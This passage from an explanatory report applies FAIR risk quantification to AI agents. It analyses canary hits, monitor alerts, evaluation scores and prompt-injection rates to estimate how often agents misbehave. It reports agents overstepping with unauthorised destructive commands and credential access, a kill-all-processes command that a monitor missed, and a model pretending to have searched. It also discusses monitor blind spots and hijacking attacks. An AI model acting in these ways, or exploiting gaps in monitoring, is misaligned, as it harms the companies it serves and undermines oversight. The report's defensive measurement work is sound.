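Srivastava and Sah illustrate it with a lender that uses AI to process 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures take effect, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% take effect, and the expected loss is $225,000. Review that costs $100,000 a month would save a net $950,000. The inputs are made up, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures.

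The formula also assumes that harm occurs only after a failure and that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold. It often won't hold for agents, because a person who approves each step also steers the agent into different situations. Human approval might also reduce harm less than the lending example suggests, since serious harm in Anthropic's flagged Claude Code sessions was more common with human approval than with the automatic monitor.

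The paper's case study misuses the formula by treating the loss from a single release as an expected loss. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure leads to harm, then solve 440 = P(F) × 0.9 × 500 to get a failure probability of about 0.98 per release. But an expected loss is an average over many releases. If Knight had made a hundred releases and only this one had failed, the failure rate would have been about 1% and the loss would still have been $440 million. Srivastava and Sah's estimate that closer oversight would have cut the loss by 83% comes entirely from assuming that it lowers the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15.

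*Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* provides some data to support the general idea by applying the same decomposition to 203 financial incidents from the public AI Incident Database. Failures were 5.76 times as likely to cause harm in highly automated systems as in human-supervised ones (95% interval 1.53 to 8.37). The researchers classified the incidents by keyword. Failures that a reviewer catches rarely reach a public database, so the true ratio could be larger. It could also be smaller if people are quicker to report harm when a machine acted alone.

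Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a later paper, drops both assumptions. The failure rate now depends on the whole system as the company has configured it, including its prompts, tools and permissions. Misuse has its own formula:

expected loss from misuse = probability of an attempt × probability that it succeeds × average severity of a success

This is close to FAIR's treatment of an attacker. Srivastava warns that the probability of an attempt can change as people respond to the controls, so an estimate holds only for the version tested and the amount of effort the testers made.

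The paper also deals separately with harm from intended behaviour, where nothing fails. An agent might delete old records on schedule, as instructed, and destroy evidence the company had a legal duty to keep. An evaluation that counted only failures would miss this. Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically.

### The vendor-risk agent

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies FAIR to an agent that checks the security of a company's vendors. The agent scans 500 vendors a day, using the public web and the company's own records, and emails vendors about weaknesses. The danger is that it could send a message that reads like a legal threat or blackmail.

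The article starts with Meta's rule that an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The vendor agent has all three, so it needs human approval or some other reliable check.

The FAIR Institute's numbers are less useful. It assumes that 0.5% of scans go wrong and concludes that the agent will send 2.5 malformed legal messages a week. It estimates that each message costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements, and puts the annual loss at $6 million to $12 million.

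But 0.5% of 500 scans a day is 2.5 a day. A figure of 2.5 a week would be right for 500 scans a week. Even 2.5 a week makes 130 incidents a year, which at the stated costs come to between $6.5 million and $32.5 million.

| Calculation | Malformed messages a year | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 130 | $6 million to $12 million |
| 2.5 a week, multiplied correctly | 130 | $6.5 million to $32.5 million |
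| 2.5 a day, every day | About 910 | $46 million to $228 million |

Hardly any company would lose $228 million a year through emails to its suppliers. The result is so high because the calculation omits susceptibility and so counts every malformed message as a loss. Most such messages would probably lead to a puzzled reply at worst. If one in 1,000 led to a legal claim, the agent would cause about 0.9 losses a year, costing $46,000 to $228,000 in total. Omitting susceptibility therefore affects the result far more than confusing days with weeks.

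The FAIR Institute recommends $80,000 of controls, including a person who must click "send" on every email. It calculates that these would reduce the annual loss from $12 million to less than $50,000, a return of nearly 150 times their cost. The controls would have to prevent more than 99.5% of the losses, but the article cites no test of them, and a reviewer with a long queue of drafts may well stop reading closely. If one malformed message in 1,000 led to a claim and the average claim cost $150,000, the loss without controls would be about $137,000 a year, and even perfect controls would save less than twice their cost.

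A sound version would treat hallucination and prompt injection as separate scenarios, whereas the article uses one rate for both. It would count emails sent instead of vendors scanned, since many scans won't lead to an email. It would also need a loss event that two people would count the same way, such as a formal legal claim or a cancelled contract.

Staff could then read a random sample of drafts to estimate how many are malformed. Lawyers could give a range for the share of malformed messages that would lead to a claim, and another for the cost. The article mentions secondary losses in the "millions", but its total doesn't seem to include them. These losses would need their own probability and distribution. To test how well the reviewer catches bad drafts, the company could slip some into an ordinary day's work and count how many get through. Srivastava proposes crediting human oversight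 only after a test of this kind. Srivastava also recommends comparing losses with what would have happened otherwise, which here should include losses from ill-judged emails that employees send to vendors.

### Guesswork in the inputs

Critics of FAIR often say that its results are only as reliable as its inputs, which for cyber risk are largely guesses. In *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from before 2018, JP Morgan's chief information security officer, Rohan Amin, called an estimate of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess".

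In *Attacking FAIR*, Jones responds to vendors of rival models, some of whom had started to talk about "FAIR fatigue". Jones argues that there will always be uncertainty, that extra data brings diminishing returns and that companies which insist on perfect data tend to burn themselves out. Jones answers the complaint that FAIR requires manual data entry by saying that it is only a model and can take its inputs from software, existing data or experts. Jones also responds to the complaint that FAIR is hard, saying that cyber risk is complex and that analysts can do a quick analysis or a detailed one.

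This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for certainty before estimating anything, but it is not evidence that the guesses are good enough to act on. The vendor example produced a figure in millions of dollars without citing any measurement of the agent.

Jones argues more convincingly that an open model lets an analyst show the working. Anyone with a calculator can find the mistakes in the vendor example, which would have been impossible if the institute had rated the risk red or if the figure had come from a vendor's secret formula.

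### Independence and Bayesian networks

The Open Group assumes that the risk factors are "independently identically distributed". In the simulation, this means that the cost of each event comes from the same distribution whatever the other events cost, and that one event does not make another more likely. Agents can violate this assumption badly, because a defective model update can make many copies of an agent fail at once. A Poisson distribution, which treats events as independent, can then greatly understate the chance of many losses in one year. With an average of one loss a year, it gives a chance of about one in nine million for ten or more.

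Frequency and magnitude may also be correlated. A company with poor monitoring will probably stop fewer bad commands and take longer to notice the damage. As Srivastava points out, a company can add up the expected losses from different scenarios without assuming that they are independent, but dependence between them affects everything about the total loss except its average.

Wang and colleagues offer a more flexible version of FAIR that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Analysts can use distributions other than triangular ones and add variables that FAIR lacks. The researchers add the steps of an attack in one extension and the choices of attacker and defender in another. For agents, an analyst could add a variable for a defective model update, with arrows to the failure rate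 of every agent that uses that model.

The researchers compared the spreadsheet tool and the network with a Monte Carlo simulation of one million samples. With triangular inputs, the two were almost equally close to the simulation. The spreadsheet tool's average divergence from it was 0.0236 and the network's was 0.0230, where 0 would mean identical distributions. The network was more accurate in several other cases, especially when loss frequencies had a long tail.

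These tests involve no actual losses, so they measure only how well each version does the arithmetic. A company that only wants long-tailed inputs can also use ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy. The network is more useful for representing causes that several losses share, though somebody still has to estimate the extra probabilities. Neil and Fenton are affiliated with Agena, whose name is on the commercial software they used.

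### How well the controls work

Linford's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* lists four categories of control in Open FAIR. Roughly, avoidance controls reduce contact frequency, deterrent controls reduce probability of action, vulnerability controls reduce susceptibility, and responsive controls reduce loss magnitude. Deterrence makes little sense for an agent that oversteps by mistake. Clear instructions may do more to lower its probability of action, as they did for Claude Code in the experiment by Qu, Zhang and colleagues.

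One bank risk manager in *Modelling cyber risk* objects that losses do not fall in proportion to controls, because defences are only as good as the weakest one. An approval step that stops 90% of destructive commands prevents little loss if the agent can find another credential that bypasses it.

Assuming that controls fail independently is also risky. Suppose an approval step misses 10% of bad commands and a monitor misses 20%. If they fail independently, both will miss 2% of bad commands. Without evidence of independence, Srivastava would put the figure between 0% and 10%. The high end is plausible if a person approves commands mainly because the monitor has raised no alarm.

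Jones also created the FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM), which extends FAIR to controls. Wan describes its three kinds of control in *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*. Loss event controls, such as an approval step, directly reduce the frequency or magnitude of losses. Variance management controls prevent, find and correct lapses, for example through a weekly test that the approval step still works. Decision support controls, such as an accurate list of each agent's permissions, help people make decisions that match the leadership's aims.

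The distinction can change an estimate considerably. The invoice agent attempts ten unauthorised payments a year, and its approval step stops nine of them. If a software update silently disables that step for 20% of the year, the step stops only 72% of the payments on average. The susceptibility then rises from 0.1 to 0.28, and the company should expect 2.8 losses a year instead of one.

Wan proposes looking for variance in the agent's own decisions too, but concedes there is no firm rule for identifying it, because disagreeing with a decision does not make it a lapse. The article contains no worked estimate. The FAIR Institute's *Building Out the FAIR CRM Framework* describes guidance on which controls reduce risk, and by how much, as still in progress.

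Companies can test their controls and allow for small samples when estimating how much harm the controls prevent. Srivastava gives a hypothetical test in which 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a control and 1 of 80 does with it. Based on the raw figures, the control appears to prevent about 96% of the harm. To be cautious, Srivastava uses the highest plausible rate of harm with the control and the lowest plausible rate without it, which lowers the estimate to 59%.

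### Few checks against actual losses

There is little evidence on how well FAIR estimates match the losses companies later suffer. The Open Group counts an estimate as accurate if the actual result falls within its range. It also describes the framework as "proven in practice" for deciding what to measure and how to use the data, but cites no comparison of estimates with actual results to support this claim.

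Loss estimates are hard to check against actual losses when those losses are rare. If a company expects to lose its database once in 20 years, a few years without a loss are consistent with that estimate and with many others, and the company will have replaced the agent long before it can tell which estimate is right. A very wide range would easily agree with the actual losses, but it would not help the company make decisions.

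The earlier factors in the chain are easier to check. An agent will probably attempt many unauthorised commands for every database it destroys, so a company can compare its estimate of threat event frequency with its own records within months.

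## What canary hits and monitor alerts say about frequency

A company that runs agents can usually count canary hits and monitor alerts long before it has any losses. With a few corrections, these counts can help it estimate how often its agents misbehave.

### What a hit records

A canary hit shows that something accessed a decoy, but not why, and the hit itself is not a loss. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes several possible causes. The agent may sweep up credential files while gathering context, or conclude that a credential it found is relevant to its task. An outsider may have hijacked the agent, or somebody may have tampered with the model or the software around it. The alert can look the same in every case, although a FAIR analyst would put overstepping and hijacking in separate scenarios.

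What counts as access depends on the decoy. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* describes decoy documents that raise an alert when someone opens them and decoy cloud keys that raise one only when someone tries to use them. An agent that reads such a key but doesn't try it triggers no alert. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment in trapping attacking agents, uses a broader definition. Its software confirms a client as an attacker if the client uses a fake credential, visits a decoy page, or sends an attack to a part of the real application where the planners expected one. The last criterion involves no decoy, so that system's count of confirmed attackers isn't comparable with another system's count of stolen keys.

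### Correcting the count

The hypothetical company with the database agent recorded 12 canary hits in six months. Doubling that gives 24 a year, which overstates the number of misbehaving runs.

Four of the hits came from an inventory scan that the company had authorised, which leaves eight. Innocent hits have many other sources. Zeltser calls decoy web links the noisiest kind of canary, because people click on them and automated build systems and document indexers fetch any link they find. A developer on a shared machine may find a planted credential and try it for real work. The company's own security tests also set off canaries. The company should remove a hit only when a record made at the time, such as a scan schedule or a test plan, explains it, because staff can think of an innocent explanation for almost any hit afterwards.

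The remaining eight hits came from five runs. An agent that tries a fake key, gets an error and tries twice more has misbehaved in one run, so the company should count it once. Repeated attempts can inflate the count. In an experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), three attacking agents used a canary and lost their access. They then made 58 more requests, some with the same canary, and the system denied all 58.

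Merging hits requires knowing which run each one came from. In its guide for heads of security, OpenAI recommends audit records that link each action to the agent, the task and whoever started it. Alert times alone may not identify the run, because alerts from one common type of decoy cloud key arrive 2 to 30 minutes late, according to Zeltser, and the database agent starts about eleven runs in half an hour.

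Next, the company needs to divide by the number of runs that could have reached a canary. If all 100,000 could, the rate is one run in 20,000, or ten a year at 200,000 runs a year. If only 40,000 could, the rate is one in 8,000, and the company should expect 25 such runs a year once canaries cover everything, assuming the other runs behave similarly.

Runs are a reasonable unit only while they stay roughly the same length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that a model that works for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If a company moves from ten-minute tasks to three-day tasks, its rate per run could rise sharply even if its rate per hour stays the same.

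### The range around ten a year

Five runs are a small sample. If such runs occur independently at a steady average rate, the number in any half-year follows a Poisson distribution, and an analyst can calculate which rates are consistent with seeing five.

The lower limit of the exact 95% interval is the average at which five or more runs would occur only 2.5% of the time. This is 1.62 per half-year. The upper limit is the average at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 11.67. Doubling both gives between 3.2 and 23.3 runs a year around the estimate of ten. In spreadsheet terms, for a count of *n* (above zero) over *t* years:

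lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2n) ÷ 2t

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2n + 2) ÷ 2t

Here χ²(p; k) is the value below which a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom has probability p. Replacing 0.025 and 0.975 with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a 90% interval of 3.9 to 21.0 a year.

If the company had not merged repeat attempts, it would have used all eight hits and estimated 16 a year, with an interval of 6.9 to 31.5. That estimate is higher and looks more precise than it should, because the formula counts the three repeat attempts as new evidence.

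Even separate runs may not be independent. If a badly worded prompt caused the misbehaviour in four of the five runs and something else caused it in the fifth, the company has seen two causes in six months. That is a rate of four a year, with an interval of 0.5 to 14.4. The company would then need to estimate how many runs each cause affects. The interval also holds only if the agent stays the same. If the company switched models in month four, the earlier records may be a poor guide to the agent it has now.

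### Misbehaviour that never meets a canary

The Poisson interval covers only chance variation in the number of runs the canaries caught. It does not account for the runs they missed, which could be a much larger source of error. If ten runs a year are caught, the estimated total is 20 if canaries catch half of all runs in which the agent goes looking for things outside its task, and 200 if they catch one in twenty.

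The catch rate varied widely in Ghifiardi's experiments, in which two small language models played attackers trying to export protected records from a simulated records service. In two sessions, each with a different kind of optional decoy, the agent touched no decoys. In a later study, Ghifiardi planted a canary key where the service had previously exposed a real one and told the agent which routes to try. The agent used the canary key in 19 of 20 sessions.

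| Placement | Sessions in which the agent took the bait | Exact 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optional decoys | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| Canary in place of the real key | 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |

The two studies used different models and tasks, so placement may not explain the whole difference, and two sessions are too few to show much on their own. The 19 out of 20 result also came from a generous test, because the agent knew where to look. Neither result should go straight into another company's estimate, but they do show that a company can't assume a catch rate near 100% just because it has planted plenty of canaries.

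These catch rates apply to agents that were already attacking. They do not measure how often an ordinary agent starts to misbehave, so a catch rate of 19 out of 20 is not a 95% rate of misbehaviour.

Ghifiardi also tested what the canary added to ordinary security. When the real key was exposed, the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions. When that weakness was fixed, it exported them in none of 20 sessions without the canary and none of 20 with it. In this test, the canary improved detection but prevented no further losses. An analyst using FAIR should therefore be slow to lower susceptibility just because a company has bought canaries, although quick detection might still reduce the size of a loss.

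A company can estimate its own catch rate by comparing two detection methods. Suppose a monitor independently finds eight runs that accessed things outside their task, and two of these are among the five that hit a canary. The canaries then caught a quarter of the runs the monitor found. If they caught the same share of all such runs, there were about 20 in the half-year. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It is also probably too low, because the canaries and the monitor seem likely to catch the same obvious cases.

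Some misbehaviour will never set off a canary. An agent that misreads its instructions and deletes the database it was supposed to maintain has no reason to touch a decoy, so canary hits are almost no use for estimating how often this kind of overstepping happens.

### From canary runs to losses

The company can connect its ten runs a year to losses with a chain of further factors:

misbehaving runs = canary runs × share that are genuine ÷ catch rate

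loss event frequency = misbehaving runs × share with write access × probability of a destructive command × susceptibility

If runs that misbehave have write access as often as other runs do, one in ten of them has it. The catch rate is uncertain for the reasons above. The probability of a destructive command is even harder to estimate, because the canary record only covers looking at a credential, which is very different from deleting a database. Tests of the agent can help estimate this probability, and tests of the company's controls can help estimate susceptibility.

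Skipping these factors and entering ten losses a year would contradict the company's records. The company has had no losses in six months, and at ten a year the chance of that would be less than 1%.

### Why most alerts can be false

Monitors have to judge ordinary actions, so they raise false alarms in a way that a well-placed canary mostly doesn't. How many of the alerts are real depends on how common misbehaviour is to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose one run in 10,000 misbehaves, and a monitor catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million runs, the results would be roughly as follows:

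| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other runs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts are real, or about 8%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the table:

share of alerts that are real = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

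Although the monitor in this example correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs, most of its alerts are false because there are 9,999 harmless runs for every harmful one. Catching every misbehaving run would raise the share of real alerts only to 9%, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.01% of harmless runs would raise it to 47%. The share would also be 47% if the monitor stayed the same but one run in 1,000 misbehaved.

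The result is less favourable for Anthropic's Claude Code monitor, which in tests blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overeager ones. If one action in 10,000 were overeager, only about 2% of blocks would be justified. Anthropic tested the monitor on only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but this hardly changes the share of justified blocks, which depends mostly on the false alarms.

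When misbehaviour is rare, subtracting the expected false alarms from the total rarely gives a usable count of real alerts, because few companies know their false alarm rate precisely enough. With 1,090 alerts in a million runs, a false alarm rate of 0.1% leaves 90 real alerts, but a rate of 0.05% leaves 590 and a rate of 0.11% leaves a negative number.

Reading a random sample of the alerts works much better. If reviewers read 200 of the 1,090 and find 16 real cases, the share is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 13%, or about 50 to 140 real cases among all the alerts. The reviewers need a written definition of a real case, and ideally two of them should judge the same alerts separately to see how often they disagree.

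Sampling helps little with the cases the monitor missed. In the example, there are ten of these among nearly a million unflagged runs, and a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged runs would have a 99% chance of finding none of them. Testers therefore have to test the monitor on runs they already know are bad. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among its methods, alongside audits of current traffic. The catch rate from such tests is reliable only to the extent that the simulated attacks resemble what the agents really do.

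The same arithmetic applies to canaries, even though their false alarm rate is usually very low. If one innocent run in 50,000 touched a canary, the database agent would produce four innocent hits a year, or 40% of the ten hits the company expects. Innocent hits are more of a concern with language models than they were with human users. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy key and lost its access. In another, a legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. Ghifiardi recommends treating an agent's use of bait as a strong but not conclusive signal.

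### OpenAI's monitoring figures

In March 2026, OpenAI published monitoring figures for its internal coding agents. Companies rarely disclose both the number of alerts and something close to the number of runs, as OpenAI did here. Over tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by employees deliberately testing the agents. It raised none at the highest severity level, which limits how common such events can be but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

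A thousand alerts in tens of millions of runs is a rate of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Removing the deliberate tests would lower this rate, but "many" is too vague to work out by how much. Removing false alarms would lower it further, and adding missed cases would raise it. "Moderate" is only an ordinal rating, so it doesn't indicate how much these cases could have cost.

OpenAI said the monitor had also flagged everything that employees reported independently. This is some evidence of a good catch rate, but employees probably notice the most obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to flag.

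The number of unmonitored runs is less certain. OpenAI said in March that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) put the monitored share of agent traffic at between 75% and 94%, after a three-week exercise in July and August. The two figures may cover different kinds of traffic. Incomplete coverage doesn't change the rate per monitored run, but at 75% coverage the company-wide total would be a third higher than the monitored total, assuming the unmonitored agents behaved like the others. They may not have, since unusual setups are harder to monitor and more likely to produce unusual behaviour. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI lists monitoring every run in full, including the model's written reasoning, among the steps it took to secure internal use.

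By October, OpenAI's system had several layers: probes that read the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Any count from a system like this should be labelled with the layer that produced it. If three successive layers each passed on 90% of the real cases that reached them, only 73% of real cases would get to a person, and a company that tested just the first layer would overestimate the system's catch rate.

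Another company with no records of its own could use OpenAI's rate as a very rough starting point. The database agent's rate of one canary run in 20,000 falls within the same range, but this doesn't confirm either figure, because the database agent's rate is based on contact with decoys and OpenAI's is based on a monitor's judgements about severity.

### Near misses

A near miss is a threat event that could easily have caused a loss but didn't. Near misses are the most useful of these signals for estimating loss frequency, because they involve real assets and usually outnumber losses. Every near miss counts towards threat event frequency, but its effect on the susceptibility estimate depends heavily on what prevented the loss.

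OpenAI describes an agent whose commands had all stopped responding because of stuck processes. The agent issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the pod. The command timed out and never ran, but OpenAI's monitor missed it. The analyst should record this as a control failure, because only luck stopped the command. If an approval step had rejected it, the incident would be evidence that the control works.

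Suppose a company has 20 destructive commands on record. Controls stopped 18, a network fault stopped one, and one caused damage. The controls failed to stop two of the 20, which gives a susceptibility of 10%, with an exact 95% interval of 1% to 32%. Counting only the command that caused damage gives 5%, but 10% is the better estimate unless the company can rely on network faults to stop such commands.

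OpenAI's example can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. It comes from a small set of situations that OpenAI replayed because the model had misbehaved in them before, so misbehaviour was far more common there than in normal work. OpenAI also judged the incident to be of low severity, and a near miss of a small loss is weak evidence about how often large losses happen. A company could record hundreds of interrupted processes and still know very little about how often an agent will delete a database and its backups.

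An analyst can judge how serious a near miss was by using the "maximum completed effect", a concept from OpenAI's security guide. It is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A blocked attempt to read a customer file and a blocked attempt to email it to a stranger may each be logged as one alert, but the second came closer to a serious loss.

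### More canaries, more hits

A company that plants more canaries will record more hits even if its agents behave as before. Suppose 20 runs in a half-year go looking for things outside their task, and each has an independent 5% chance of touching any given canary.

| Canaries | Expected hits | Expected runs with at least one hit | Runs that misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.2 | 20 |
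| 24 | 24 | 14.2 | 20 |

If an organisation plants four times as many canaries, it gets four times as many hits, but its risk doesn't rise. The risk may even fall slightly, because the security team learns about more of the misbehaviour and can act on it. Alerts also increase without any rise in risk when engineers make a monitor more sensitive or extend it to agents that nobody was watching before.

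This makes the raw count a poor indicator for a board. A security team whose managers want the count to fall can lower it by removing canaries. Reporting the share of runs that touched a fixed set of canaries is safer, with new canaries reported separately until they have their own history. The fixed set needs occasional checks because the records look the same whether a canary has stopped working or an agent has stopped misbehaving.

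Even with the same canaries, a small change in the number of hits is weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed. For example, the database agent might go from five runs with canary hits in one half-year to nine in the next, with the same total number of runs in each. If the underlying rate had not changed, 14 such runs would still split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time.

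## What evaluation scores say about frequency

Canaries and monitors produce counts only after an agent is deployed. Evaluations can produce a number earlier, and testers can spend an afternoon staging a situation that might occur once a year in real use. But the same percentage can mean very different things depending on how the testers obtained it.

### Ordinary failures, successful attacks and possible failures

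| What the testers do | What the score estimates | What a loss frequency also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent ordinary work | How often it fails without an attacker | The difference between the tests and real use, and the susceptibility |
| Attack it, for example with hidden instructions | The chance that an attack succeeds | How often attacks occur, and the susceptibility |
| Try everything to make it cause a particular harm | Whether it can fail in that way at all | A separate estimate of frequency |

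Only the score from ordinary work resembles a frequency, and even that can mislead if it averages trivial and costly failures. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, OpenAI's GPT-5 misbehaved at an average rate of 8.52% when it ran in an open-source agent called smolagents. That average included a 50.5% rate of errors in the body of the code and a 0% rate of file-deletion errors. For 20,000 runs a year, it would predict about 1,700 failures, perhaps none of them file deletions.

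Rates from real use have the same problem. *Wink* (2026) used automatic classifiers on 42,920 real sessions with a coding agent and found misbehaviour in about 29% of them. People still use the agent, which suggests that not every one of those sessions caused a loss.

Tests in which people try to make an agent fail by any means are more useful for estimating the size of losses than their frequency. If testers get the database agent to delete both the production data and the backups, the company knows that its worst case includes losing both. One success in 500 attempts is enough to show this. Even 400 successes wouldn't show how often the loss would happen in normal use, because the testers chose the attempts. Finding no such failure is weaker evidence about the worst case, because testers can miss failures. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning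 behaviours before release "remains challenging".

### How often attacks occur

In the hijacking scenario, the number of successful attacks a year depends on how many items the agent reads, what share of them contain an attack, and how often an attack succeeds. Researchers have measured the success rate many times, but the share of items containing an attack only recently. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. They looked for text that people can't see on the page but that an agent still receives. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one of them, a small, fast model, carried out 19% of the attacks. After they removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any.

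An agent using that small model and reading a million such items a year would therefore obey about 0.06 attacks a year, or one every 17 years. The rate is low because attacks are rare, even though 19% of them succeed.

However, projects vary a lot around this average. More than half of the attacks targeted a project's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code or running automated checks, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied their targets. A well-known project with a powerful agent should expect far more attacks than average. The search also covered only hidden text, so it would have missed attacks in visible text.

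*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, about eight per million. Many were not attacks in the usual sense, since some site owners only wanted to stop AI systems copying their content. Models obeyed up to 8% of the instructions when they received a page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

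The earlier hijacking example used an assumed rate of one malicious instruction per 2,000 support tickets. At the GitHub rate, an agent reading 2,000 tickets a year would encounter one attack about every 1,650 years. Neither figure comes from the company's own inbox, so the company would do better to search a year of old tickets.

The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a hijacking attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

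If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would have made success practically certain. They evidently weren't, probably because some attacks work quickly and others hardly ever do. An analyst therefore can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker by compounding a single-attempt score, and needs to estimate attackers and attempts separately.

### Three failures in 1,000 tests

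The hypothetical database agent issued unauthorised destructive commands in 3 of 1,000 test tasks, a rate of 0.3% with an exact 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.87%. The agent has write access in 20,000 runs a year, so applying that rate directly predicts 60 losses a year, with an interval of 12 to 175.

That means 30 losses in the half-year on record, when there were none. If the true average were 30, the chance of a half-year without a loss would be about one in ten trillion. The direct calculation leaves out two factors:

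loss event frequency = runs with write access × test failure rate × test-to-use ratio × susceptibility

The test-to-use ratio is the agent's rate of destructive commands in real runs divided by its rate in the tests.

The production record, which shows no losses, limits the product of these two factors. If losses averaged three per half-year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none, so higher averages are hard to reconcile with the record. Three is a tenth of the predicted 30, which limits the product to about 0.1. This limit assumes that the test rate is exactly 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.06%, the limit would be about 0.5, and if it were 0.87%, the limit would be about 0.03.

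In each case the upper limit is still six losses a year, because it comes entirely from the production record. The record gives no lower limit, so the combined factor could be 0.1 or 0.001.

The test becomes more useful when the company can separate how often the agent issues destructive commands in production from how often an approval step stops them. If the agent behaves in production as it did in the tests, and the approval step stops at least 90% of its destructive commands, removing that step could lead to 60 losses a year. If the agent hardly ever issues such commands in real work, removing the step would change little.

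The company can find out which is closer to the truth by counting attempted commands. Suppose its logs show six attempts in the 10,000 runs with write access, all of them blocked. The rate in use is then 0.06%, a fifth of the test rate. With only six attempts, susceptibility could still be as high as 39%, so the company would have a better estimate of how often the agent attempts these commands than of how often its controls fail to block them.

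### A comparison of test rates with real use

OpenAI has published one of the few direct comparisons. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the rates at which models misbehaved in tests with the rates in real ChatGPT conversations. One of OpenAI's standard tests uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For GPT-5.4, four of the nine categories in this test came out as follows:

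| Category | Failures on the hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Test rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | None |

The hard prompts predictably overstate the real rates, but the amount varies widely, which is a bigger problem for an analyst. Sexual content was the most common of the four failures in real use, but it had a much lower test score than harassment or violence. A company that learned to divide one score by 330 could not safely do the same with the next. The last row shows that a failure with a test score of zero can still occur in real use.

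Williams and colleagues then tried a more realistic test. They took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the failures. After release, they applied the same grader to real replies.

The simulation worked much better than the hard prompts. The researchers could compare the two methods in 13 cases where a failure's real rate changed by at least half between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the hard prompts did so in 7, about as well as chance. Most of the simulated rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

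One forecast greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many.

The simulation was also not clearly better than a simple forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, which was not a significant advantage overall. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8. A company replacing its agent's model can therefore start from the old model's record and use tests mainly to look for large changes.

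The study has limits as evidence about agents. The main comparison covered chat replies and excluded business and coding traffic. OpenAI was testing its own models, although it registered its forecasts before looking at the results. The failures were bad replies, most of which cost nobody any money.

### Why the test-to-use ratio differs from one

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) separates internal validity, whether a score measures what it is supposed to, from external validity, whether the result carries over to real use. Problems with either can change the ratio.

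Testers tend to choose difficult or dangerous tasks, because easy ones produce few failures. Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 test tasks involved deleting data, and all three failures occurred there, a failure rate of 1.5% on deletion tasks. If only 2% of real runs with write access involve deletion, or 400 runs a year, the company should expect six destructive commands a year from them, rather than the 60 it would get by applying the overall failure rate of 0.3% to all runs with write access.

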